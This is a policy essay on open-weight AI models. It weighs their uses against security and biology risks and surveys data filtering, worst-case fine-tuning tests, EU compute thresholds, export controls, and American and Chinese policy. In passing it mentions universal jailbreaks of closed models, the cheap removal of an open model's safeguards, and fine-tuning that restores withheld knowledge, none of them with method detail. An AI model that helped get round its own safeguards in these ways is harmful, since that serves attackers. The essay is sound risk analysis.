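Supporters of open weights can cite uses that even a free API could not serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on a phone, with no signal, to diagnose diseased cassava plants. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

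Privacy is a strong reason for hospitals and banks to use downloaded weights, because they may not be allowed to send their records to another company. They can run the model on their own computers instead.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its safety research. Developers of closed models also regularly retire old ones, and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters on closed models can also block legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated online behavior, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed.

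Open weights also let small companies compete without paying for training. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours to train, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. The supplier also can't later change the model or take it away from companies that build on it. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026 (by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 for generated text), customers of its open-weight models could in principle have moved to another company running the same weights.

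Developers of closed models decide what those models may do, which gives them political as well as commercial power. As more people get information and write to each other through these systems, a few companies gain a great deal of influence over public life. Open weights let others choose different rules.

Mozilla campaigns for openness, but its report also describes drawbacks of open models. None of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models were 12 points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla attributes to tooling. Open weights also give users only partial independence, because they can keep the versions they have but depend on a handful of Chinese companies for new ones. In August 2026, eight of the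 ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

Most of these benefits don't require dangerous abilities. A model can recognise a sick cassava plant without being able to write exploits, and a hospital can summarise its records with a model that can't attack Chrome. These examples strongly support publishing most models, but they are weaker support for publishing every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar argument for tiers of release linked to safety, instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed.

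Security is the hardest case because attackers and defenders want the same skill. After Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. The slow repairs after Mythos Preview's release support Papadatos's argument, but they also show how much defenders need help.

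### Whether GPT-3's record applies to later models

People sometimes argue that GPT-3-class models spread to everyone's laptops without causing a disaster, so stronger models can probably spread too.

The premise is shaky, since nobody has counted what people did with those models, and it leaves out the harm from open image models. But there is good evidence for a narrower claim about propaganda. The Russian operators of 2026 had access to models far better than GPT-3, and they still recruited staff, invented people and forged documents, so writing seems to have been one of the easier parts of their job. The August campaign reached few people despite its AI-written posts. If better writing doesn't bring propagandists an audience, a free copy of GPT-3 was unlikely to bring them one.

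That is a reason to worry less about models whose main dangerous skill is producing text, but it is much weaker evidence about models that can do the hard part of a crime. Few people can turn a software flaw into a working attack, so a model that can do this gives many attackers an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. GLM-5.2 never gained full control of a program in Anthropic's tests, but GLM-5.3 sometimes did. An absence of harm after GLM-5.2's release therefore could not have shown that GLM-5.3 would be safe to publish, and an absence of harm after LLaMA's release would be even weaker evidence.

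Judgments of marginal risk can go out of date quickly, as the framework's own treatment of security shows. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had done so successfully. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption about access held for the organisations that received Mythos Preview but not for most others, and the assumption about balance is now in serious doubt. By September 2026 Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, though they added that the same skills could help defenders.

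SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both security and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks or the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the security test on it, so the comparison of the two models' security skills is less certain.

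CAISI found a similar but less stark result. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with, and they allowed it to help build exploits. The model may be harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but that resistance offers limited protection when weights are public, because people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

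Closed models can also be misused. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards on almost any topic, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker can already get the same help from a closed model, publishing an equally capable one adds less risk. But xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses because they run the models themselves.

The evidence on biology is much thinner than on security. Testers can check on a computer within hours whether an exploit works. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers ask models questions about them and grade the answers. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet, and they note that information may not be the main obstacle to an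 attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than GLM-5.2, so they can't rule out a danger from current ones. GLM-5.2 answers such questions, but that doesn't show that its answers would get anyone closer to a weapon.

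## What developers and governments can still control

A developer that doesn't want its model to explain how to make biological weapons can leave the relevant text out of the training data. Only the developer can do this, and only before training. Later, regulators, chip exporters, cloud companies and the defenders of likely targets can act too, but many of their measures become less effective as models get cheaper to train and run.

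### Removing dangerous facts from the training text

Refusals trained into a model do not reliably survive once its weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text and the others on versions from which software had removed documents about biological threats.

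The software first searched the documents for listed terms such as "pathogen" and flagged about 8% of them. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document. A milder filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. It removed 5% of the text in that stage, compared with 9.4% for the stricter filter. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

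The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In the hardest format, which didn't let a model compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

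The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. This fits Li's finding that models have to store facts they can't work out. A filtered model never stored the facts that remain in a model trained to refuse.

But 10,000 steps does not take much computing power. Each attempt took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The training text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

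Filtering also can't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence the team tried withstood such passages combined with further training. But anyone who already has the passage needs the model less. The experiments covered only small models not trained to hold conversations, and they relied on multiple-choice questions, which are a weak substitute for laboratory work.

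Filtering training data works best for removing facts that appear in a small share of documents. It is much less promising for limiting a model's ability to attack software. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at this to its general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

OpenAI tried a weaker form of filtering on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It cut several biology datasets by about half, with no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training text had not been cut this way.

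OpenAI also tested how dangerous someone else could make gpt-oss after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained two private copies of the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might, making one as capable as possible in biology and the other as capable as possible at attacking computer systems.

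Both modified copies of gpt-oss performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

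OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or the equivalent level in security. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival models no extra training, so the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added.

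This is a better basis for a decision than counting how often the published version refuses. For example, tests of GLM-5.2 as published could not have shown how much further training by Z.ai would improve its ability to build exploits.

The method has three weaknesses:

- The result describes the training methods of August 2025, while the weights stay public as methods improve.
- OpenAI set the danger level, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome.
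- Comparing each release with existing open models can justify a long series of small increases, as with GPT-2's staged release. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level helps prevent this, provided that the developer doesn't move it.

### Compute thresholds in European law

A regulator can't run such tests on every model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, uses training compute as the criterion.

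Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer has to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer also has to test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

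Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. LLaMA's original research-only licence would not have qualified. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

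GPT-3 and LLaMA came out before the Act, but they show how the lines work:

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | No | No |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Epoch AI's estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

LLaMA-13B was slightly better than GPT-3 on most tests, but it falls below the lower line and GPT-3 does not. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index but falls below the upper line, while Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model from 2024, is well above that line.

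These mismatches grow as training becomes more efficient. EU negotiators agreed on the upper line in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model equal to one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need far less three years later:

10²⁵ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is below even the lower threshold. The sixfold rate is very uncertain, but at half that rate the figure would still be only 3.7 × 10²³. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) similarly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

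In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model itself. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test, and a regulator can check the figure against records of processor use. The EU AI Act allows for mistakes in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the upper threshold as a systemic risk or change the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

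The biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, which is a good argument for using thresholds to find the first model with a dangerous ability. Thresholds don't help much with the cheaper models that spread the ability later, which are the ones that reach home computers. Lowering the thresholds to catch those models would also cover many harmless ones.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are public, the order would affect only the official copy.

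### Export controls on chips, cloud services and weights

Governments can also restrict access to what developers need to train models. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI processors to China. FDD, a Washington research group that supports the controls, wants them to cover chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how (FDD, 2025). It argues the controls can delay China's AI development and give the United States time to get ahead.

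Critics doubt that the delay matters much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers have adapted by making their models more efficient. In an August 2026 article, Just Security concluded that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI, because people everywhere can download and adapt open models.

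Chinese open-weight models lag by only a short time, so the controls on data-centre chips have not kept China far behind. The controls may still have lengthened the lag, but nobody knows how short it would be without them. They also act mainly on training. Once a Chinese company has published a small model, they do nothing to stop someone from running it on a laptop.

Cloud services give governments more lasting control than chip exports do, because an operator can close an account, but a government can't easily retrieve an exported chip. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Such checks could also make it harder for criminals to rent a server to run GLM-5.3. But customers can turn to operators in other countries, and an operator can't easily tell what a customer does on a rented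 machine. Cloud controls also stop restricting users once an equally capable model can run on a home computer.

The United States has also tried to control the weights themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a U.S. rule published in January 2025 created an export category for model weights but excluded any model whose weights were public. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those less powerful than the best open model. It would therefore have covered less as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

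Just Security argued that extending such controls to open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal analysis site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on published weights come too late, because developers have already lost control of them. Chips, rented computing power and unpublished weights are better targets, because a company still has to hand something over or keep a service running.

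Controlling access to a hosted model can be very effective, but also crude. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam describes. No government could have disabled GLM-5.3 for all its users after its release.

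### American policy on open weights

The US government has so far been reluctant to restrict the publication of model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but it depended on the government noticing a danger before someone published the model.

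A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. It described them as useful to start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American values abroad. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their weights.

Security concerns led to a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government tests of models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only makers of leading closed models would have to submit them and that open models from American companies were exempt. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add powerful open-weight models. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026),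 in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

An exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. The exemption does less harm while American open-weight models trail the leading models by about six months. But voluntary American tests don't cover Chinese developers, which publish the most capable open-weight models.

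Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Other proposals that year included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. Several signatories have a commercial interest because they publish open models or sell the hardware to run them, but universities and small companies would also lose access under such restrictions.

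Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. An American ban could stop American companies from publishing new weights and make law-abiding companies remove existing ones, but it could not delete private copies or stop a foreign developer from posting a new model. It might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

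On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen found that this use was already widespread and often hard to track.

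The chairmen compared these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen expect models to be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

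*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports on 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do much less to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. Criminals don't follow procurement rules, and a strong American open-weight model would give them another option.

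### Whether China has limited open releases

China still lets its companies publish model weights, but it is considering limits. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and sharing in AI and for security and "controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against focusing only on the call for openness and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Earlier that month, officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

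On 16 October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for download, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence and critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

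Most open releases would probably continue under the draft. According to an account linked to Chinese state television, the draft offers automatic licences for them, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the draft was still open for public comment. It is less clear how officials would treat a future model that writes exploits at least as well as GLM-5.3.

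China's draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through APIs and apps, but would control transfers of the underlying technology. The United States did almost the opposite when it exempted published weights in January 2025 and restricted access to two hosted models in June 2026. China's approach better reflects what a government can undo, since it can shut down a service later but can't recall a file. Automatic licences would weaken that approach unless officials also checked the models before approving them.

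An effective Chinese restriction would probably slow the spread of new abilities more than any American one, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. It would also deprive many foreign researchers and small companies of new versions of the models they rely on.

### Hosting sites, licences and procurement

After a model is published, governments and developers can still make it less convenient to get and use. A hosting site can remove the model's download page or versions stripped of their safeguards. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments focus on the companies that provide access to models and drop export controls that don't work.

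This would probably deter casual users, but it has little effect on determined ones, as Meta found with LLaMA. Liability could also lead cautious hosts to remove harmless models, because they would bear the legal risk and gain little from keeping them.

A licence mainly restrains businesses that the developer can identify and sue. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. This requirement gives the developer a source of income but does little to prevent crime.

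A government can apply a procurement rule to suppliers anywhere by refusing to pay those who break it, but the rule covers only what the government buys. It is also hard to enforce when suppliers don't know which model is inside a product. The House chairmen therefore also want an "AI bill of materials" that would list a system's components. The list would depend on suppliers reporting accurately, and checking it would be expensive.

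### Preparing for wider access

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should not rely on stopping the spread of capable models. As the cost of a given ability falls, they would have to monitor more and more people and computers to contain it. Toner proposed preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

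*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparations into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. A government might avoid some attacks on software by prosecuting people who sell attack tools. Companies could defend themselves by fixing flaws and watching their networks for intruders, and they could keep backups to recover from attacks that succeed.

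Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and check whether the sequences they request belong to a dangerous pathogen. Hospitals and laboratories can also watch for unusual outbreaks. These defences work no matter which model an attacker used, if any. But a buyer may find a company that doesn't screen, and detecting an outbreak early reduces the harm without preventing the attack.

The length of the buffer depends on the attacker. A criminal group that can rent a server only has to wait out the shorter open-weight lag, until the weights are released, while someone with only a laptop faces the longer home lag. The AISI researchers describe the lag in security skills as a short window for defenders and note that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence.

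A buffer helps only if the preparations fit into it:

time to spare = lag − time to find flaws − time to write fixes − time to install them

Suppose the lag is 120 days. If defenders take 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, 45 to write and test a fix, and 60 to get most users to install it, they finish 15 days too late. These figures are illustrative, but repairs after Mythos Preview's release were also slow. Early access for defenders and simpler updates would both help them finish in time.

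Attackers have already used downloadable models. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model contributed, but even large banks were evidently not ready for the attack.

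Adaptation has other weaknesses. It can shift the burden from the company that releases a model to hospitals, schools and small businesses that had no part in the decision. Some harms have no good defence, such as sexual images that people make of a classmate on their own phones. Each new ability also starts another buffer, and defenders may still be dealing with the previous ability. These are reasons to delay the release of a dangerous model as well as prepare for it, particularly when defenders have a specific plan for the extra time.

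The table lists the measures roughly in the order in which they apply to a model.

| Measure | Who acts | What it acts on | What ends its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developer | Facts the model could learn | Someone supplies the missing text or trains the model on enough of it |
| Export controls on chips | Governments | Large training runs | More efficient training, other chip suppliers or rented computers abroad |
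| Compute thresholds | Regulators | Developers with large training runs | Equally capable models that need less compute |
| Worst-case testing | Developer or government testers | The decision to publish | Publication, or new training methods that make the result out of date |
| Controls on unpublished weights | Governments and the developer | Copying and access | A leak, publication or an equally good open-weight model |
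| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies | Training and running large models | Operators that don't check, or models that fit on home hardware |
| Removal by hosting sites | Hosting companies | Easy downloads | Other sites, file sharing and existing copies |
| Licences | Developer and courts | Businesses that use the model | Users who ignore the terms or whom the developer can't identify |
| Procurement rules | Governments | Suppliers' choice of model | Undisclosed models, or the repeal of the rule |
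| Patching | Software makers and users | Known flaws | New flaws, or machines that nobody updates |
| DNA screening | DNA makers | Orders for dangerous sequences | Suppliers that don't screen, or sequences that the check misses |
| Detection | Network operators, email services and health authorities | Attacks and outbreaks under way | Attackers who learn to avoid notice |
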